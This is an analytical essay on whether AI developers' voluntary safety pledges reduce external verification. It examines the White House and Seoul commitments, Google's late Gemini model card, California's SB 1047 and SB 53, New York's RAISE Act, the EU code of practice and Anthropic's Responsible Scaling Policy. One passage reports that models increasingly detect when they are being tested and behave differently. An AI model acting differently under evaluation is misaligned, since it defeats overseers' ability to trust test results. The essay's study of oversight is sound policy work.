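# Whether voluntary safety commitments by AI developers erode external verification

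## What the question means and how it can be tested

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law obliges a company to make. AI developers have made many such promises since July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to a list of pledges at the White House. Soon afterwards, Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, called it an open question whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Some critics fear that the pledges will block regulation. They also worry that a pledge may persuade officials, journalists and competitors that a company is looking after safety, so that they check it less than they otherwise would. Defenders of the pledges expect them to increase this outside scrutiny.

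### What the companies promise

The most detailed pledges take the form of a safety framework, a company's own document linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which require a company to put certain safeguards in place if tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, sets one threshold at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model above that threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends the safeguards needed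 to do so.

The word "voluntary" has become less exact since 2023. California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate document explaining how its practices align with such laws, while its older framework still covers the practices that go beyond them. But as Model Republic notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, these laws let companies decide the substance of their frameworks and do the verification themselves. For example, a developer may have to publish a threshold but can still choose where to set it.

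### What counts as verification

External verification means that a party outside a company's control checks the company's claims, using more than the evidence the company chose to publish. The idea has a longer history in arms control than in AI. In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel of government experts described verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. The panel said verification is meant to detect violations, deter them and build confidence among the parties.

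*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim or commitment is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. The audits it proposes would do both, with deep access to non-public information. Several co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the definitions are still useful.

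Self-reporting falls short of verification even when it is honest, because a company checking its own work can easily miss mistakes and inadequate evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models that drew on a survey of their internal use. METR reviewed the argument using non-public material and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the company's conclusion on other grounds but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

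*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management standards, but it acknowledges that published documents alone could not show whether companies put their commitments into practice. Similarly, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed, so its scores cannot distinguish a company that kept a promise without disclosing it from one that broke it.

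Testing a model comes closer to verification, but an outsider can test a model thoroughly and learn nothing about how well the company guards its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy), how it uses versions it never releases, or whether managers pressure the safety team to sign off early. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access as of December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Involving a government does not by itself turn testing into verification. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* points out that officials and companies can exchange a good deal of information in a voluntary review without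 anyone establishing compliance with a standard.

Scrutiny is broader than verification. It includes attention from regulators, the press, researchers and rivals, whether or not they can verify anything. The two can move in opposite directions, since a company may be widely criticized in the press without ever being inspected.

### The claim and its rivals

Critics claim that safety pledges cause what economists call crowding out, in which a pledge reduces outside checking, or the demand for it, below what it would otherwise have been. The strongest version of their argument is that checking takes time, money and expertise, and everyone who might do it has other work. A detailed and seemingly sincere safety policy therefore gives a legislator a reason to take up another bill and an editor a reason to assign another story. Because nobody outside the company can enforce the policy, the company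 gives up little in return for less scrutiny. Sincerity doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because people stop watching the very companies that seem to mean what they promise. The public then has less protection than if the company had promised nothing.

An early version of the argument appeared a month after the White House pledges in a Press Herald commentary, *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023), which warned that voluntary commitments tend to offer "false assurance". A recent version is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released in November 2026 ahead of Anthropic's share offering. Its signatories, who include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its pledges. The accompanying press release, the Center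 for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the company's branding with its conduct. The statement does not allege that anyone has checked Anthropic less as a result. It is also itself a form of scrutiny, which the safety branding seems to have provoked.

Much of what critics write supports only the weaker claim that pledges are no substitute for external verification. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that companies can violate their frameworks without serious repercussions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes self-reporting as the only accountability mechanism behind the pledges, and adds that no external body could demand a justification when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025. The claim about self-reporting is slightly too strong, since METR had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk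 reports by the end of 2025. All of these criticisms could be true even if pledges do not erode external verification. Outsiders verified very little at these companies before the pledges, so any erosion would mostly mean that new checks were never created, rather than that existing ones were lost.

The claim also bundles together three groups who might behave quite differently.

Voluntary commitments might lead regulators to inspect less or lawmakers to legislate less. The second effect is called forestalling when a company makes a modest pledge to avoid a stricter law. It matters most for AI, because in 2023 there was very little government inspection to cut back. Evidence of forestalling would be a bill that stalled or was narrowed while its opponents cited the pledges.

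Voluntary safety commitments might lead reporters to scrutinize a company less. One test is whether, after something goes wrong, they question a company with a reputation for safety as hard as they question one without.

Voluntary commitments might make rivals less likely to challenge each other's safety claims. A competitor has the expertise to recognise a hollow claim and a commercial motive to expose it, but it may prefer to stay silent if it has signed the same pledge and kept it no better. This is a conjecture about motives, and at least one piece of evidence seems to count against it. Brundage and colleagues record that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems, although they did so by agreement.

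The opposing hypothesis, crowding in, is that a pledge increases outside checking, for example by giving critics a standard or lawmakers a template. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped its own policy would have a similar effect. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the principles behind them later helped inform laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the proposed mechanism does not depend on it. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that legislators need evidence that a rule is workable, and that a voluntary trial supplies it. However, if the resulting law requires companies to publish more documents but gives nobody the right to check the underlying evidence, the pledge will have increased scrutiny but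 not verification.

Pledges might also have no effect on external scrutiny. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a study of environmental self-regulation, uses the economics of signalling to explain why a pledge might carry no information. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones cannot afford to send it, and adopting a code of conduct costs almost nothing. An official who understands this will inspect exactly as before. Scrutiny would then depend on budgets, accidents and elections. Anthropic itself gives an explanation that does not involve pledges, attributing slow government action on AI safety partly to a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth.

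### Why the claim is hard to test

Crowding out is a statement about two worlds, one in which a company made a pledge and one, otherwise identical, in which it did not. Nobody can observe both. The obvious substitute is to compare companies that pledged with companies that did not, and the trouble is that the two groups differed to begin with. In symbols:

observed gap = effect of the pledge + gap that would have existed anyway

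Comparing companies that have made safety pledges with companies that haven't can make pledges seem to increase outside scrutiny when they actually reduce it. Suppose, hypothetically, that companies with pledges receive ten serious outside inquiries a year and companies without them receive four. Pledging appears to add six inquiries. But suppose the companies that pledged are also the largest and most closely watched, and would have received fourteen inquiries without pledging. Then pledging crowded out four inquiries (10 − 14 = −4), while the difference in size and prominence added ten (14 − 4 = 10), which together produce the apparent increase of six.

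The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If well-run factories are the most likely to join a voluntary programme, and inspectors already visited them less often, the programme will seem to have reduced inspections even if it had no effect.

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of this but creates another problem. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. Anthropic notes that by early 2026 they could run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Scrutiny ought to have grown with the risk. Even if it did, the pledges could still have crowded some of it out, because it might have grown more without them.

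Almost every leading AI developer has made voluntary safety commitments, so there is hardly any comparison group for testing their effect. METR's list of twelve companies with such commitments includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Evidence from other fields is therefore useful, despite the differences in subject. Environmental regulators oversee thousands of plants, some in a voluntary programme and some outside it, so researchers can compare the two groups. Experimenters can show a corporate pledge to a randomly chosen half of their subjects, which prevents differences between companies that pledge and those that don't from distorting the result. In arms control, states have made similar promises under very different inspection rules.

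### When less checking is reasonable

A fall in checking, even if proven, is not necessarily a loss. The United Nations panel lists the degree of trust between the parties and their record of compliance among the factors that should influence how much verification an agreement needs. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, writes, "The more trust, the less need for verification." Inspectors' time is also limited, so spending less of it at safe plants leaves more for dangerous ones.

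Toffel and Short found regulators making this trade in a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that offered lower penalties to companies which agreed to monitor themselves and report their own violations. On average, regulators reduced their scrutiny of participating plants. The reduction was concentrated among plants with clean records, which got what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday" and went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Plants with worse histories showed no clear improvement, and regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of them. Toffel and Short judged in the later version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), that the reduced scrutiny appeared to be warranted.

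The other case is complacency, in which checking falls without evidence that the risk is lower. That evidence has to come from somewhere other than the pledge. Fewer inspections find fewer violations, so a cut in checking can produce a clean record that seems to justify the cut. American environmental regulators had years of compliance history to help them tell good plants from bad, but there is no comparable record for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes the lack of standardised external audits and describes how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments as an evidence gap. A regulator who checked an AI developer less because of its pledge might be right that the risk was lower, but would have little evidence for that.

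### Five questions to ask of any case

Nine cases are relevant to the claim: four from AI, three from research on corporate self-regulation and two from arms control. Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable. Most of the questions are about how good the checking was, and the last is about whether the pledge changed it.

1. Who promised what? The United Nations panel counts the precision of an obligation's wording among the factors that decide whether anyone can detect a violation. No check can catch a company breaking a promise to take safety seriously. A promise to hold back any model above a stated threshold is different.

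2. Who could check it, and with what access? The checker may have had only published documents, or the public product, or internal records and staff. It matters especially whether anyone could look in places that the inspected party had not itself pointed out.

3. Who chose the checker, and who paid? Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. Even an unpaid assessor may depend on the company's goodwill for access next time.

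4. What did a discovered failure cost? The same UN panel holds that verification deters only if violators face "clear and assured consequences". For a company these might include a fine, a lost licence or a bad week in the newspapers. If it can simply rewrite the promise, the cost may be close to zero.

5. Did scrutiny rise or fall against a fair comparison? The comparison might be a similar company, factory or country that made no pledge, or the same one beforehand, with allowance for whatever else was changing. Without such a comparison, a case can show how crowding out might work but cannot show that it happened.

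## The White House and Seoul pledges and the laws that followed

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio. The remaining commitments were to publish reports on what each major model could do and where it failed, study AI's risks to society, and build systems to help with problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

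None of this created an inspector. Under the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies use "independent domain experts" for testing, but each company chooses its own. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, published on the day of the announcement, that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. But the Biden administration offered the pledges as an immediate measure while it pressed Congress for a law, not as a replacement for one, and the companies intended to keep them only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

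In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 organisations made more specific promises about severe risks. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, and the organisation would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Companies largely met the deadline, at least in form. Wildeford, writing from Paris, counted new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

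The Seoul promises on outside checking are much weaker. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under paragraph I, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Paragraph VII commits them to public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and leaves that judgement to the company. Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help to assess their models, so a company could keep this promise by explaining that no outsider did.

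Even an explicit promise of access had not guaranteed it. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

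### What a score from public documents can show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tried to measure how well companies had kept the White House pledges. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies using documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

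OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average was about 53%. (The journal's abstract page gives 52%, the abstract in the published paper gives 54%, and the individual company scores average 52.5%.) Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The body of the published paper gives 22.9%, but that doesn't match its own details. Three companies led with two of the three indicators and eleven had none, so the other two had one each. That makes 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

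A company may have scored zero on weight security only because it kept its measures secret, since the companies had promised to publish evidence for just one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. Points can also mislead. The researchers credited companies' statements about themselves and used no news reports, leaks or outside analysis. Only Anthropic got the point for insider threats, because its security standard mentions a programme to detect them, but nobody checked whether the programme works. Several companies that make no image or audio models got full marks for watermarking.

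The scores therefore show little more than whether a company published something. Their one sign of outside access is the credit for sharing information with government, which only OpenAI and Anthropic received, because both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. The other 14 companies had made the same pledge but produced no public evidence of a similar arrangement.

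Vague wording also protected companies from criticism. A year after the White House meeting, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined the rewards companies offered for reporting flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran these programmes but excluded jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety efforts, thought even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied with the pledge.

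### Google's late model card

Outsiders are much more likely to catch a company that breaks a promise to publish. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as its most capable model yet. It did not publish a model card with it, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. Two weeks later Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the omission with Google's promises at the White House, in a G7 code of conduct and in Seoul. Google told them it had tested the model before release and that a report was on its way. It did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

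Google's head of product for Gemini had already explained the missing report by saying that the release was "experimental". By then Google had opened the model to all its free users, TIME reported. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. A fuller version on 28 April mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter about the episode. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their representatives asking them to sign. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, accused the company of breaching paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments. It asked the company to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers of every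 model and the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). It also told TIME that three private groups and the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the institute had received the model only after its release. Google had not told reporters this in April.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for a safety report, so Google could argue that publishing a card three weeks late still met its commitment. PauseAI acknowledged something like this in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger because journalists had asked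 Google directly whether governments were involved in its testing, and for months it did not say.

This is fairly good evidence of crowding in. Google's promises gave journalists and legislators a standard to hold it to, and without them a late document would probably have been a much smaller story. The pressure also got Google to release some new information, but it did not give outsiders the power to check the tests, and the only obvious consequence for Google was bad publicity. The critics focused on Google although xAI was the worst offender, having also signed in Seoul and then released its Grok 4 model in July without any safety report. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

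Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. A detailed safety report was available on launch day in November 2025, as The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* shows. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) publicly named several of the model's outside testers. The criticism may have contributed to this, and so may new legal requirements. By then California had enacted a requirement to publish such reports, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August.

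### California's two bills

California is a good place to look for signs that pledges forestalled regulation, because its legislature passed two bills on the same subject a year apart.

The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that the bill only required large developers to do the safety testing they had already pledged to do. Anthropic, drawing on its experience with its own framework, asked Wiener in a July 2024 letter to remove most of the enforcement that could happen before any harm occurred. Under its proposal, companies would design their own safety plans and be liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted some of these changes, and Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed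 its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", a complaint critics also make about voluntary pledges. He did not cite companies' promises as a reason a law was unnecessary, so the veto is weak evidence that such promises forestall legislation. The earlier amendments fit that theory better, since Anthropic, which had a voluntary framework, had argued successfully for a lighter law. However, Anthropic was asking for a different kind of law rather than none.

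A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener had expanded the new bill in July 2025, following the advice of a group of experts Newsom had convened. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits that group with a "trust, but verify" approach.

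Legislators then removed much of the verification from SB 53. An August 2025 draft still had a section on independent third-party audits, according to the outline in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the final law has none. The California Legislature's analysis of the amendments shows that legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made confidential the assessments developers conduct of models they use internally. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

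The pledges appear in the law itself as a reason for passing it. In the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature notes that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. It also finds that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concludes that reporting must be mandatory. The companies' voluntary practice gave legislators a model for the requirements, and its gaps gave them a reason to impose them, which is close to the opposite of forestalling legislation.

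California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework and comply with it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance and protects employees who report dangers.

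Some of these duties closely resemble the Seoul pledges. A large developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, which is roughly the disclosure described in paragraph VIII. It must publish this by the time it deploys a new model, so a card three weeks late would now be a violation. A developer could still try the "experimental" defence, because the law does not count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to let others help develop or evaluate it, but that would be hard to argue for a model open to hundreds of millions of people.

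No outside party has to check any of this. A framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the company decides who they are and what they see. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full law. A company can also change its framework instead of breaking it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

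The law also does not necessarily bind a company to its most ambitious promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. The voluntary document can promise more than the binding one, and the company can weaken the voluntary one without breaking the law.

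An early accusation under SB 53 depended on the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Before 2026 the dispute would only have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word. SB 53 made it a legal question, but OpenAI had still written the rule in question and held most of the evidence.

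California has since opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and served the company with a subpoena in September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation concerns a hacking incident that SB 53 did not cover. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called the omission a mistake.

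### New York and the European Union

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to a rewrite modeled more closely on SB 53, and the maximum fine fell to $3 million.

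The rewritten RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require an independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state attorney general will enforce it, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

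Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all of these regimes, including the European Union's AI Act. This is less true of the Act itself, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, more than two years before the White House pledges. The frameworks had more influence on the code of practice the Commission published in July 2025, which explains how developers of the most capable models can meet the Act's requirements.

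The AI Act obliges those developers to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by signing the code, which commits it to writing a safety framework and sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but Meta, which refused to sign, still has to meet the Act's requirements.

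The code comes closer than either state law to requiring outside checks. Signatories must have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. This requirement covers testing models but not auditing whether the company follows its framework.

The larger difference is in the regulator's powers. Among the pledges and laws described here, only the AI Act gives a public body an explicit right to inspect a model without the developer's consent. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

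### A step towards law or a drain on effort

Supporters and critics of the pledges made predictions that this record can partly test. Paul Christiano, a researcher who promoted safety frameworks, expected in 2023 that they would make effective regulation easier to achieve. He thought they would show lawmakers what companies could already do, give the public something definite to criticise, and make it respectable to argue that dangerous AI might require costly precautions. He did not regard them as a substitute for regulation, and would have had serious doubts about them if he had expected them to hinder it.

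Wildeford also described pledges as an early stage in making law, comparing them with the safety practices that airlines adopted before regulators required them. He added that pledges could have legal effect without a new statute, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often consider what others in its industry do. Once most developers test for a certain danger, a developer that doesn't may find it harder to defend itself in a lawsuit. But he thought the threat of public anger or government action would work only if people kept paying attention.

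By contrast, the Center for AI Safety argued in *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, published soon after the Seoul summit, that frameworks did not deserve most of the safety movement's "political energy". It accepted that they were useful as one layer of defence, but argued that campaigning for them had brought diminishing returns since the White House pledges. It wanted binding requirements instead, including legal duties for the companies that make and operate AI chips.

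This claim is more modest than crowding out. It concerns how a small group of campaigners divided its time, and could be true even if regulators and the public never became complacent. It is hard to test, because nobody recorded what the campaigners would otherwise have done. The pledges did not absorb all of their effort, since the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was a sponsor of SB 1047, which was already before the California legislature when the newsletter appeared.

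Christiano and Wildeford have the stronger case on whether laws would follow. Within about two and a half years of the White House meeting, California and New York had enacted laws built around the companies' frameworks, and the European Union had a code that drew on them. California legislators cited the voluntary frameworks as a reason to act. The pledges are only one possible reason that some governments did not legislate. British ministers, for example, had promised to make companies share their safety tests, but TIME noted reports that they delayed their plans in order to align with the Trump administration.

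The record gives less support to the hope that these laws would be effective. California and New York mostly required what leading developers were already doing, namely writing frameworks and publishing reports. SB 1047 and the August draft of SB 53 would have required audits, but neither requirement became law. The pledges may have contributed to this by making self-written frameworks look like the natural content of a law, so that anything stricter seemed excessive. The European Union, which began drafting its law before the pledges existed, did give its regulator the power to inspect. But it also regulates technology more heavily in general, and industry lobbying could explain the weaker American laws even without the pledges.

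California officials are still pushing for outside checks on AI developers. In December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would require the five fastest-moving developers to submit monthly safety reports and have them independently verified, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

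## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its outside reviews

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Over those revisions, the company's promises shifted from what it would do toward what it would disclose. METR has reviewed several of the disclosures, often with access to internal material, so the policy is a useful case for examining whether voluntary commitments encourage or discourage outside review.

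### The promise to pause

The original policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. A model that reached a certain ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, needed the next level of protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to stop until they were, so the promise became known as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earlier commitment as a promise to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same.

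Once Anthropic announced that a model had crossed a threshold, outsiders could check whether the matching safeguards existed before the release. But Anthropic ran the tests to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also defined only the second and third safety levels in detail, leaving the fourth and higher levels largely blank to fill in as it learned more.

The commitment changed the company's behaviour at the third level. To meet that level's standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' prompts and the model's responses and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It switched these protections on in May 2025. The same month, it narrowed the security half of the standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

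Anthropic had already loosened smaller rules after failing to meet them. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with a looser requirement. Anthropic was candid in publishing the list, which nobody outside the company could have compiled.

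### What version 3.0 put in its place

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do. A second list covers what the whole industry ought to do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

Most of the demanding requirements are on the industry's list. For example, one threshold is the point at which AI systems could do the work of a large team of top researchers or dramatically speed it up. For that threshold, the industry's list includes a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not steal the model, which would probably mean the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. In its list, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, central records of all critical development work, and published reports on how these are going.

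Two conditional promises to pause remain in an appendix. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will delay until it has matched them. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either condition holds. Version 3.1, issued in April, made explicit that Anthropic can also pause in other circumstances.

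Anthropic's main argument for the change was about competition. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that the policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company added that governments had been slow to act and that some of the safeguards it might need later were beyond any single company. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have filled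 in the levels it had left undefined with requirements that were easy to meet, but said that this would have betrayed the intent of the policy.

The point about ambiguous thresholds is sound. The argument from competition is weaker than it looks, because the policy says that the situation Anthropic is worried about "has not yet arisen". A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard, and Anthropic dropped this promise before keeping it became hard.

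Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a list of nine reasons to doubt the company, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objected that the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote for its legal duties contains nothing binding about models it uses only internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that both documents were necessary for flexibility and that the company's sacrifices for safety, such as its strict biological filters, far outweighed Calvin's list. His reply fairly answers the charge of bad faith but not the complaint about commitments, because a commitment is supposed to remove flexibility.

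The signatories of a statement that the Center for AI Safety joined in November 2026 accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its pledges. "Quietly" doesn't fit this case, because Anthropic announced the rewrite, explained it, and kept the old versions online.

The new promises in version 3 differ in kind from the earlier ones, which matters for outside checking. An observer can see whether a company held back a model, but a company can keep a promise to publish its reasoning even if that reasoning is poor. The value of version 3 therefore depends heavily on who reads the reasoning and what they are allowed to see.

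### When an outsider must look

Version 3 created two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, safeguards and related work. Anthropic grades itself against the goals and can change them, though it says it will try not to lower one merely because it has failed to reach it. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. In the first one, Anthropic said it would go beyond the analysis in the system cards it publishes with each model. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board, must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous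 anyway.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires a full external review of a report only when the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the automated research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The designated officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide whether a report meets that definition.

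Under these rules, Anthropic does not need outside review of a report on a model just short of the threshold, even if it redacts the report heavily. A serious failure in the company's biological safeguards would not require outside review either, because the trigger concerns only automated research.

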